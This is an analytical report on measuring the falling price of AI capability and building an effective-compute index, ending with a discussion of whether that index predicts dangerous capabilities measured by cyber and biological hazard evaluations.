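Extending the window to August 2026 would raise the rate to 0.73, the figure in the first version of the paper. Zhu took the August prices from live pages and the prices for all other months from archived ones. The live pages included hundreds of listings that the archive had never captured. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Zhu concluded that the apparent drop in prices came from the change of source and ended the window in July.

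### The same ranking with different spacing

The measured price fall depends on how the regression treats error in the capability estimates. The 0.51 comes from a method that Zhu chose in advance, which draws 20 plausible values of each model's capability from its benchmark scores. Because the draws ignore prices, they add noise that weakens the link between capability and price and makes the measured fall smaller. Treating each estimate as exact gives 0.89. Regression calibration, which pulls imprecise estimates towards the average for models that entered in the same month, gives 0.75. Zhu says the data cannot show which is right.

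Zhu then audited the capability scale in four steps, first checking whether each benchmark score reflects the capability it is supposed to measure. It may not if a model saw the questions during training. The planned test compared models released before and after each benchmark came out, but this was impossible for seven of the ten anchors, which are older than nearly every model in the data. A backup test, which could cover nine anchors, compared models released in different years. Six of the nine, including the widely quoted MMLU and GPQA Diamond, worked differently for newer models than for older models of the same estimated capability. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

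The other steps went better but were less informative. The scores were too sparse to show whether capability is one thing or several. The scale agreed well with outside measures (its rank correlation with Epoch AI's index was 0.93), but Zhu notes that almost any competent scale would pass that check. Zhu had expected the scale to be least precise for the best models, but it was most precise for them because developers and testers run them on more benchmarks.

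The most important result is that rebuilding the scale without the six suspect anchors made the price index fall much more slowly, though it barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.998).

| Treatment of error in capability | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
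| Estimates at face value | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Figures are yearly falls in logs, with 95% intervals. When the estimates are taken at face value, the models' average gain in capability barely changes, but β drops from 1.00 to 0.48. The difference between the columns is within the margin of error for plausible values, but not for the other two treatments.

A made-up market with four models shows how this can happen.

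| Model | Price | Capability, scale A | Capability, scale B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old small model | $1 | 1 | 1 |
| New small model | $1 | 2 | 2 |
| Old large model | $4 | 3 | 5 |
| New large model | $4 | 4 | 6 |

Both scales rank the models in the same order, and on both the new models score one point higher than the old ones at the same price. On scale A, the large models score two points higher than the small ones and cost four times as much, so the price doubles with each point. The new models' one-point gain therefore means that the price of a given capability has halved. On scale B, the large models score four points higher than the small ones for the same fourfold difference in price, so each point raises the price by 41%. The one-point gain then means that the price of a given capability has fallen by 29%, which in logs is half the fall on scale A.

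Any index of effective compute that converts points on a capability scale into multiples of compute has the same weakness, so a high rank correlation between two scales provides little reassurance.

### Simpler adjustments for quality

André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) built quality-adjusted price indicators for the OECD in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*. According to Zhu, their combined index for text, image and audio models fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, a decline of 0.88 a year in natural logs. That rate is near the top of Zhu's range, but it covers an earlier period and more kinds of model.

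The OECD's methodological note *AIKoD data* describes the database behind this work, which holds catalogue prices from 51 cloud providers in 11 countries. The quality of a text model is a weighted average of four measures, which cover undergraduate-level questions, graduate-level questions, users' preferences and novel tasks. A formula adjusts the output price of reasoning models for hidden intermediate tokens, which customers pay for but don't see. As written, it multiplies the price by final tokens divided by all tokens, which would make reasoning models look cheaper, so the intended ratio is presumably all tokens divided by final tokens.

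*Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary paper by Bontadini, Corrado and two other economists (2026), uses an even simpler adjustment, dividing each leading model's token price at launch by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It argues that hedonic methods suit AI poorly because progress comes in jumps, not through steady changes in a fixed list of features. Across 21 releases from March 2023 to March 2026, it finds that the token price fell by 24.5% a year and the adjusted price by 38.5%.

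The size of that adjustment means little, because the index has no natural zero. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so dividing by the score treats GPT-5 as 1.15 times as good. If Epoch AI had set them at 30 and 50, GPT-5 would count as 1.67 times as good, and the adjusted price would fall faster. Zhu's regression avoids this problem because shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't affect its result, although changing the spacing between scores unevenly does.

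### The cheapest way to reach a score

Other researchers choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. This requires no assumption about the spacing between scores, because a model either reaches the chosen score or doesn't. But the result can depend heavily on which score they choose.

In the best-known study of this kind, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price per token at equal performance from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

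*The Price of Progress* looked instead at the cost of running a whole benchmark. It combines the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on the test. For each benchmark, it regresses log cost on score and date. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For these, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, the estimate is a 4.7-fold fall a year, but it rests on only 13 data points and its 90% interval runs from 0.7× to 32×, so the cost may not have fallen at all.

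Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023, averaged over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, they used the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and limit on answer length that reached it.

A summary of that work by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, reports that in January 2025 an early o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004, a 725-fold reduction. Comparing prices at a fixed score avoids the spacing problem, but contamination could still distort the result. GPQA Diamond is one of the six anchors that Zhu's audit flagged. If newer models were trained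 on some of its questions, a cheap model could reach 75% without being as capable as the old one, and the example would exaggerate the fall in price.

### Why the rates differ so much

The table converts the main results to the same unit, the factor by which the price falls each year.

| Study | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Each model's own price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07× |
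| Zhu, hedonic | All models, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× (1.1× to 2.4×) |
| André and colleagues | Text, image and audio models | March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Record-setters, per benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 10× |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest option for a given score | From 2023 | 13× |
| Cottier and colleagues | Cheapest model, per token | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9× to 900× |

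Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from which models they include. The lower rates cover all models on sale, while the higher ones cover only those that offer the best value for money. When *The Price of Progress* includes all models instead of only record-setting ones, its estimates drop from 5.3× to 3.8× for science and from 11.7× to 7.0× for mathematics.

Neither approach weights models by how much people use them. Zhu could do this for 56 models in 2025, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many different models. The hedonic index fell 7-fold a year without weights and 22-fold with them, while the matched-model index rose. The group is small, and the interval for the weighted figure runs from about 5-fold to 58-fold. Still, the result suggests that an index that weights all models equally may badly understate the fall in the price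 of what customers buy.

The price of a capability level also falls more slowly as the level gets older. Roodman and Bye find that it falls at a rate of 75× a year just after a model first reaches the level, but at only 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest this is because a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A study that starts tracking prices when a level is first reached will therefore find much faster falls than one that tracks levels many models have already reached. Zhu's data fit this account. Among models better than the typical model of January 2025, the lowest price fell by only 1.6× a year. Among models good enough to have ranked in the best quarter at that time, it fell by 2.3× a year.

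When a price series is short, the estimated rate of decline also depends heavily on the statistical method. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fits straight lines to the cost of reaching given scores on the Aider Polyglot coding benchmark. The halving time is 2.43 months with ordinary least squares, 1.41 months if the fit allows for error in both variables, and 1.03 months if it swaps the two variables. Over a year, these rates reduce costs by factors of 31, 365 and about 3,200.

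The last major difference is whether studies measure the price of tokens or of finished work, which matters most for reasoning models because their answers are long. Zhu tried to build an index of the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a standard set of tests. Three versions gave a rise of 0.31 a year, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48, and all three intervals included zero. The company Artificial Analysis had measured token use only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu applied those counts to earlier months. The index also included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data. It therefore neither supports nor contradicts their 13× figure, which is based on the cost of actual test runs.

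### An index of AI production

In a staff paper for the Bank of Canada, Korinek and McKelvey used price trends to estimate the real output of the US AI industry. They converted data centers' electricity use into working hours for each type of chip, then multiplied those hours by rental prices to get total spending, which reached $219 billion in 2025.

To measure the price of running models, Korinek and McKelvey divided the models on OpenRouter into tiers of capability and recorded the lowest token price in each tier. They chained the monthly changes with a Fisher index, adding each new tier the month after it appeared. This matched index compares tiers rather than individual models, so it falls whenever a cheaper model reaches an existing tier. It fell by 97% a year, or 35-fold, compared with 7% a year for Zhu's matched models. The periods differ, but the contrast shows how much the measured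 fall depends on what counts as the same product. Because answers were getting 2.2 times as long each year, Korinek and McKelvey reduced the 35-fold fall to 16-fold.

They calculated that output from running models grew about 39-fold in 2024, because spending grew 2.45-fold and the price of a given result fell 16-fold. For training, they used the threefold yearly efficiency gain estimated by Ho and colleagues and got 8.8-fold growth. Averaging the two gives a 24-fold increase in AI production, or growth of 2,290% in one year.

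That average is a Laspeyres-type calculation, which gives too much weight to whatever grew fastest. Given the equal split of spending between the two activities in both years, a Fisher index would give √(39 × 8.8) = 18.5. Over 2024 and 2025 together, the published rates compound to 567-fold growth and the Fisher rates to about 343-fold, so the choice of formula alone changes the total by a factor of 1.65.

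The same figures imply that running models became 12.5 times more efficient, because output grew 39-fold while computing capacity grew 3.12-fold. That is four times the efficiency gain Korinek and McKelvey assume for training. Either efficiency improved much faster for running models than for training them, or part of the price fall had other causes. They had to assume that profit margins stayed the same, and they say they have limited information about those margins.

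### What to remove from a price

The price of completing a task can be split into four factors:

price per task = tokens per task × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

The list price of completing a task with an AI service depends on the number of tokens used, the compute needed per token, the cost of hardware, and the seller's markup over its costs. Multiplying the first two gives the compute needed for the task, and an efficiency gain is a fall in that product. Customers who receive discounts may pay less than the list price.

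Suppose the list price per token at a given level of capability falls tenfold in a year. The table isolates the part of this fall that comes from efficiency, using Korinek and McKelvey's figure for longer answers, a 30% fall in hardware costs, and invented figures for discounts and markups.

| Step | Calculation | Fall remaining |
|---|---|---|
| List price per token | | 10× |
| Average discount grows from zero to 20% | 10 ÷ 0.8 | 12.5× |
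| Answers become 2.2 times as long | 12.5 ÷ 2.2 | 5.7× |
| Markup shrinks from 2 times cost to 1.25 times | 5.7 ÷ 1.6 | 3.6× |
| Hardware costs fall by 30% | 3.6 × 0.7 | 2.5× |

Three-quarters of the tenfold fall has gone, even though growing discounts worked in the opposite direction.

*The Price of Progress* makes two of these corrections to real data. To limit the effect of margins, it uses only open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. It then removes the effect of a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs. Its prices already account for longer answers because they cover whole benchmark runs.

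| Yearly fall in cost | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models of all kinds | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Record-setting open models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Record-setting open models, hardware removed | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| All open models, hardware removed | 0.85× | 1.9× |

The estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year comes from the third row. In mathematics, leaving out proprietary models removes more than half of the original fall in price, possibly because competition was reducing the profit margins on those models. The hardware correction may be slightly too large. It is based on Epoch AI's figure of a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which is only a 23% fall in cost and would leave 3.5× and 3.6×.

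The bottom row is more worrying because, among open models in general, the cost of a given science score did not fall once the effect of hardware was removed, although the interval (0.4× to 1.7×) allows for some progress. The paper suggests that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed or skills that the benchmark doesn't test. But counting only record-setting models also selects for lucky scores and unusually low prices, so the true rate for comparable models may well be below 3×.

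Another way to remove hardware costs is to compare the prices of old and new models at a single point in time. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues did this with what providers were charging for open models in mid-2025. All the models ran on current chips, so cheaper hardware could not explain why newer ones cost less for the same quality. Prices fell by 3× to 4× a year in a regression on all the models and by about 12× a year among record-setters. This approach also cancels out any software improvement that lowers the cost of running old and new models equally, so it could miss part of the efficiency gain.

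Profit margins are harder to remove. One reader of that analysis noted that even providers of open models may set prices for fast service rather than for the lowest possible cost. Gundlach and colleagues agreed, and hoped that using the cheapest provider's price would reduce the problem. Investors may also be subsidizing prices. The economist Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much flatter the price curve would be if it included AI companies' losses. If those losses grew relative to sales, some of the fall in prices came from a growing subsidy.

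Outsiders can see almost none of the discounts that AI providers give. Large customers negotiate private contracts, and many providers charge less for work that can wait or for text the model has recently processed. Zhu doesn't know whether such discounts have grown or shrunk. They can matter a great deal, since repeated text makes up a significant part of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified. *The Price of Progress* had to use current prices for repeated text because no historical ones exist.

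Even a perfectly cleaned price measures the efficiency of running a model, not of training it. Suppose a developer halves a model's size and trains it on three times as much text to reach the same capability. Each answer then takes half as many operations, so running efficiency doubles. But training compute, which is proportional to size times text, rises by 50%, so training efficiency falls to two-thirds of its previous level. Distillation can have a similar effect if training compute includes the teacher's. The threefold gain from prices matches the threefold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for training, but the two figures measure different things, so their agreement is weak evidence for either.

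Prices also cover only capabilities that are already on sale. *The Price of Progress* found that achieving a fixed benchmark score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while running the record-holding model became 3 to 18 times more expensive. Falling prices therefore reflect a catch-up gain and can't be used to measure the frontier gain.

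## Building an index step by step

An index of training has to start from training runs rather than prices. A statistical office or research group could build one in seven steps, and at each step one choice tends to affect the result more than the others.

### Question, capability measure and reference algorithm

The first step is to write down the question the index should answer. Someone who wants to know how soon a small group could copy today's best models needs the catch-up gain, and someone forecasting the best models needs the frontier gain. This choice matters more than any other at this step, since Scher's catch-up estimates are 16× to 60× a year, while the other central estimates from past models run from 1.7× to 6×.

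The question should also specify which compute to include. Until reasoning models arrived in late 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, so leaving out post-training made little difference. The omission matters more now. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training and couldn't yet scale post-training up to the size of GPT-4.5's run.

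The second step is to fix the capability measure, including its version, before calculating anything. The main choice is whether the measure covers post-training. An index based on loss would have missed about half of the progress in the public models that Ivanov studied. If the office uses a capability scale, it should compare the compute that two methods need to reach the same score rather than convert points into compute, because Zhu's audit showed how much the spacing of scores can change a result.

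The third step is to choose reference algorithms and publish their code, data and settings. The result of this step depends most on how well someone has tuned the old method. Wen and colleagues made a standard optimizer up to twice as fast by tuning one setting. If a badly tuned reference doubled the apparent gain in each of five yearly links, the index would be 32 times too high.

The reference also needs a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that leading developers train their models for up to 100 times longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends, to save compute when the models run. Comparing such a model with a reference designed to minimize training compute would make the new methods look worse than they are, so the office should apply the same rule to the model and the reference.

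### Measuring, linking and weighting

The fourth step is to measure the gain at both the old and the new compute scale. Suppose last year's best model took 2e25 FLOP and this year's took 1e26, and the new method's gain is 2 at the smaller scale and 2.5 at the larger one. The developer has already trained the old method at the old scale and the new method at the new scale. It still needs two comparisons:

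- Training the new method with 2e25 FLOP adds a fifth to this year's compute bill. To find the matching run of the old method, the developer has to extend the old scaling curve to 4e25 FLOP, twice its last point.
- Matching this year's best model with the old method would take 2.5e26 FLOP, 12.5 times the last point on the old curve. No company would spend that much on an inferior model, so this figure has to come from extrapolation.

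The length of that extrapolation matters most at this step. A developer can shorten it by scaling up the old method part of the way, say to 5e25 FLOP. The reverse comparison requires no extrapolation, because the new method can match last year's model with about 1.1e25 FLOP.

Patel and Han's small public experiment can serve as a template for this work. They tested every combination of old and new recipes with old and new data, and repeated runs with different random starting points to estimate the noise. They doubt that their results apply to large models.

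The fifth step is to link the periods. If each developer has a separate chain, identical models can get different values, as the two-period example showed. The office should therefore publish one sequence of reference methods and apply it to every developer. The result then depends on the compute scale at which the index switches from one method to the next.

If the index covers more than pretraining, the sixth step is to weight the inputs. Suppose pretraining stays at 100 units while reinforcement learning grows from 1 unit to 30, at the same price per unit. Adding up the units gives growth of 1.3×, and weighting each input's growth by its cost share gives 1.5×. Converting the resulting capability into pretraining compute might give about 10×, the gain that Epoch AI estimated for the first reasoning models. The choice of method affects the result far more than the exact weights do. The first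 two methods measure the developer's inputs and the third measures the resulting capability, so the choice should depend on the question set in the first step.

The last step is to publish a range and a policy for revising it. The main choice is which uncertainties to include in the range. A range that covers only measurement error will be much too narrow, even over two years.

### A three-period example

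The example needs a growth rate for compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. It lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP.

Suppose the best models of three successive years take 2e25, 1e26 and 5e26 FLOP to train, using methods A, B and C respectively. We use invented gains, in which each new method has a gain over the previous method of 2 at the previous year's compute and 2.5 at its own year's compute. The gain keeps rising by 25% with every fivefold increase in compute.

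With method A as the base, the second model counts as 2.5 × 1e26 = 2.5e26 FLOP, or 12.5 times the first. The third model is equivalent to a run of method B with 2.5 × 5e26 = 1.25e27 FLOP. At that scale B's gain over A is 3.55, so the third model counts as 4.4e27 FLOP, or 222 times the first.

With method C as the base, the third model counts as 5e26 FLOP. C would need 5.4e25 FLOP to match the second model and 7.8e24 to match the first, so effective compute grows 64-fold from the first model to the third.

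| Index (year 0 = 1) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Efficiency gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 5 | 25 | |
| Old base (method A) | 12.5 | 222 | 8.9× |
| New base (method C) | 7.0 | 64 | 2.6× |
| Chained, geometric mean of both references at each link | 10.7 | 115 | 4.6× |
| Chained, common sequence switching at the previous year's compute | 10 | 100 | 4× |

The common sequence multiplies a gain of 2 by fivefold growth in compute at each link. If it switched at the current year's compute, the gain at each link would be 2.5 instead of 2, and the total would be 156.

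Even with exact inputs, the efficiency gain ranges from 2.6× to 8.9× across the four indices. If each gain had been 2 at every scale, all four would equal 100. The choice of base matters more here than the uncertainty about compute. Compute growth of 4× or 6× a year would put the common sequence at 64 or 144, while the four indices range from 64 to 222. I expect the real tilt between neighbouring years to be smaller than in this example, but nobody outside the leading companies can check.

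An office could publish 100 as its main figure, with 64 and 222 beside it. It should report the measurement error separately, so readers can see which part of the range better data would remove.

The example also assumes that compute keeps growing at the historical rate. Epoch AI finds that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027. Growth in compute would then slow from 5× a year to about 3×, unless something else, such as adding chips faster, made up the difference.

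### How errors compound

Ho's 80% interval for algorithmic progress looks wide even over one year, at 2× to 50×. The table shows the total efficiency factor if the rate stays constant for the whole period.

| Period | At 2× a year | At 10× a year | At 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 year | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 years | 4 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 5 years | 32 | 100,000 | About 312 million |

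Over five years, the highest figure is almost ten million times the lowest. The uncertainty about compute is far smaller, since growth of 4× to 6× a year compounds to between 1,024× and 7,776×, a less than eightfold difference.

The range is this wide because the same error repeats every year. If each year's error were independent, high and low years would partly cancel, and the five-year range would shrink to roughly 2,700 to 3.7 million. Real errors probably lie between these two cases, because random noise in test scores cancels over time, but a wrong assumption about how compute affects capability distorts every link in the same direction.

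Comparisons over short periods are much easier to trust. Over three months, the highest and lowest rates differ by only a factor of 2.2. Researchers can also train neighbouring methods at similar scales, instead of extrapolating 65,000-fold as Gundlach and colleagues had to for 2012 to 2023. Some errors also cancel when we compare one period's growth with another's, as the scaling exponent did in OpenAI's loss record.

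The interval between comparisons can also be too short. A 1% error in loss can produce a 22% error in estimated compute. Twelve monthly links with independent errors of that size would typically leave the yearly total off by a factor of two, while a single annual comparison would be off by 22%. More frequent links reduce the bias from the choice of base but let more noise accumulate. Quarterly links look like a reasonable compromise, with a direct annual comparison as a check.

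The timing of releases also makes short-run figures hard to interpret. If gw is right that OpenAI released two years of accumulated research at once in early 2026, a quarterly index would have shown little progress for two years and then a sudden jump. Each link would correctly measure what OpenAI had adopted, but the jump would be a poor guide to the next quarter. Each short-run figure should therefore appear next to a multi-year average.

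### Data that only developers hold

Outsiders can carry out every step with small public models, but for frontier models they don't even know the raw compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, which is more than two years of growth at 5× a year. Researchers have no estimate for half of the models in Our World in Data's chart, and the companies that built the leading models have not disclosed figures for any of them.

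An index of the frontier would need:

- the training compute of each model, divided between pretraining, reinforcement learning and the writing of training text by other models
- results from this year's methods trained at last year's compute
- last year's methods continued towards this year's compute, with the fitted scaling curves
- loss on a fixed set of texts, with the tokenizer stated
- the date and scale at which researchers first tested each important method
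- spending on each input, including experts and failed runs

Davidson asks AI companies to publish the second and third items so that outsiders can judge whether a software intelligence explosion is likely. METR's requests concern loss. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI released its record, Ajeya Cotra of METR said she hoped other companies would do the same. Anthropic did so within two weeks. Loss alone doesn't explain the bend in OpenAI's curve, and Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help. The training compute of the 13 models would be a good start.

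Compute is probably the easiest item to get. Ritchie points out that companies already track it for regulators and could publish it the same day. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler et al., 2026) argues that publication should be compulsory. One reader of Ritchie's article objected that companies count FLOP in different ways, so their figures wouldn't be comparable. The objection is fair, but a counting rule could fix most of the problem if it covered cases such as abandoned runs and models that use only part of their network for each token.

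The other items are more sensitive. Pachocki acknowledges that even the loss record gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and a scaling curve for a new method would reveal far more. Statistical offices have long handled this problem by collecting confidential figures from firms and publishing only totals. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Such evaluators could calculate the links and release only the gain and its error range.

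### What official practice would require

A United Nations paper explains that the agencies behind the consumer price manual split it into two volumes, one on compiling an index and one on theory. The UN Statistical Commission endorsed the practical volume as an international standard, according to Modern Diplomacy's *New manual helps countries measure inflation by tracking prices* (2020). The IMF says the practical volume is more prescriptive than its predecessor wherever possible, and offers second-best and sometimes third-best options for offices that can't yet meet the ideal.

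An AI index could use that structure. Ideally, the office would train the old and new methods at both scales. Its second choice would be to train the new method at the old scale and extend the old curve a short way, and its third would be a regression on past models. The office would label each link with the option it used.

To chain an index, price statisticians generally update the weights at least every five years and calculate the old and new baskets for an overlapping period, so that the new series starts where the old one ended. Researchers building an AI index could create this overlap today for public recipes by running both the old and new methods at the scale where the index switches from one to the other. They couldn't do this for the leading companies' private methods, and they couldn't set reliable weights without the developers' spending figures.

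Statistical offices seldom revise a consumer price index after publication, because pensions, wages and contracts depend on it. When they find a mistake, they correct it under a published policy. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics routinely revises its chained consumer price index, because the formula needs spending data that arrive late. The Bureau publishes a preliminary figure and finalises it about a year later.

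An AI index would need both arrangements. Research estimates change too much to be final on first release, as the revisions by Gundlach and colleagues and by Zhu showed. But a developer has to know before a training run whether the result will cross a legal threshold. The office could keep one series fixed for legal use, correcting only outright mistakes and applying those corrections only to future runs. It could revise a second series for researchers once a year, keeping every earlier version available and tracing each revision to new compute figures, test results or a new method.

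Disclosure is the easiest standard to meet in part. An office could immediately publish its formula, reference code, test procedure and revision dates, but it could not show that its sample represents the frontier while so many leading models lack a compute figure. For now, only an index of public pretraining recipes at modest scale could satisfy most of these requirements, and its title should state that scope.

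## Whether effective compute predicts dangerous capabilities

Governments and developers mostly want an index of effective compute as an early warning that a model could help someone build a weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research. For that to work, effective compute has to predict general capability, and general capability has to predict scores on hazard tests, which measure skills that could cause serious harm. Those scores also have to be informative about what people could do with the model in practice. There is less evidence for each of these links than for the one before it.

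### From effective compute to general capability

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models and found that one number per model captured roughly 80% of the variation in scores. Within a family of models, that number rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Some families got more capability from the same compute, so Ruan and colleagues converted each model's capability into the compute a reference family would have needed, which is a measure of effective compute. They could also predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks fairly well from the scores of weaker models. However, all of these models came out before reasoning training.

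Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, relate effective compute to METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They assume that the horizon Y depends only on the efficiency gain A multiplied by training compute C. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. With a further assumption about how research compute turns into better methods, this implies

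ln Y = constant + γ ln A + γ ln C

To check the formula, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods stay the same while compute varies. They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own constant and fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The largest models fell slightly below the fitted line, perhaps because developers had trained every size on the same amount of text, which is too little for a very large model. Correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9%. Many of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

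The check also doesn't test the assumption that matters most for an index, that a method three times as good is equivalent to three times the compute. The two families differ in A, but the fit gives each family its own constant, which absorbs that difference. The fit would look just as good if better methods had half or twice the effect of extra compute. A proper test would measure A separately, in retraining experiments, and then check whether models with the same A × C have the same time horizon.

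Estimates of how much effective compute lengthens the time horizon also depend on the method. The horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3× a year. If compute grew 5× a year and efficiency 3.5×, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, then a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon about 2.6 times as long. A second method uses Epoch AI's capability index. When the index came out, Epoch observed that a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the horizon. A tenfold increase in compute adds 10 to 15 points, depending on whose slope we use, which would make the horizon 4 to 8 times as long.

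Pretraining loss has a similar problem. It predicts a model's overall strength after pretraining very well, which is why Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, but it is much less informative about particular skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss curve. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) identifies another limitation, proving that, for a wide class of language models, a highly confident model will get some inputs wrong with a negligible effect on its measured loss.

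### From general capability to hazard tests

Most hazard tests measure knowledge and skills that also have ordinary uses, so we expect scores to rise with general capability. Richard Ren and colleagues found this in *Safetywashing* (2024), where they reduced the benchmark results of dozens of models to one capability score and compared it with results on tests that safety researchers use. More capable models did much better on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Ren and colleagues were mainly worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. For an early-warning index, though, we want capability and hazard to be strongly correlated.

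Some of that correlation comes from the passage of time, because two series that rise steadily over the same years will correlate even if different things drive them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling about every eight months, close to METR's figure for software. A better test is whether a model that is unusually good for its release date is also unusually good at dangerous tasks.

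Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passes this test. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations in April 2026 to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one scale and puts the model seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). On Anthropic's version of the general capability index, the model was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. So the jump in cyber skill was about as large as the jump in general capability would suggest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead on the cyber scale. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated network attacks, and concluded that the gains weren't limited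 to one family of models.

A model that does well on general benchmarks does not always do as well on cyber tasks. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, had strong general results, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, found it significantly below the latest leading models on cyber tasks. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives partial credit for steps towards running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% of GLM-5.2, another open Chinese model, as TechInformed reports. But it did not reach the final step on any task, while the strongest models in the comparison reached it on an average of 20.

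The Decoder suggests distillation as one explanation. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly on another model's answers about general knowledge and programming, Kimi K3 would do well on general tests without learning to write exploits. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Whatever the cause, the general score would have made Kimi K3 look more dangerous than the exploit test did.

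Two models can also perform equally well on one hazard test but differently on another. AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cyber tasks and on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model even when it came out, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI can't tell whether models stall on the long attack because they lack cyber skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

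Anthropic's 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models reports that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored almost the same on a standard software benchmark, at 72.5% and 72.7%. Anthropic also asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small and the error margins were more than ten points either way, but Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 and not to Sonnet 4. A trigger based on the software benchmark would not have distinguished the two models.

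Epoch AI's general index could not have shown the cyber differences because it includes almost no cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index that adds 34 of them. The method forces cyber scores to rise at the same overall pace as general ones, so the index can show that one model has jumped ahead, but not whether cyber skills are improving faster than general capability. This matters for triggers set years in advance, because if dangerous skills improve faster, a trigger based on general capability will come later and later relative to those skills.

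### From test results to real harm

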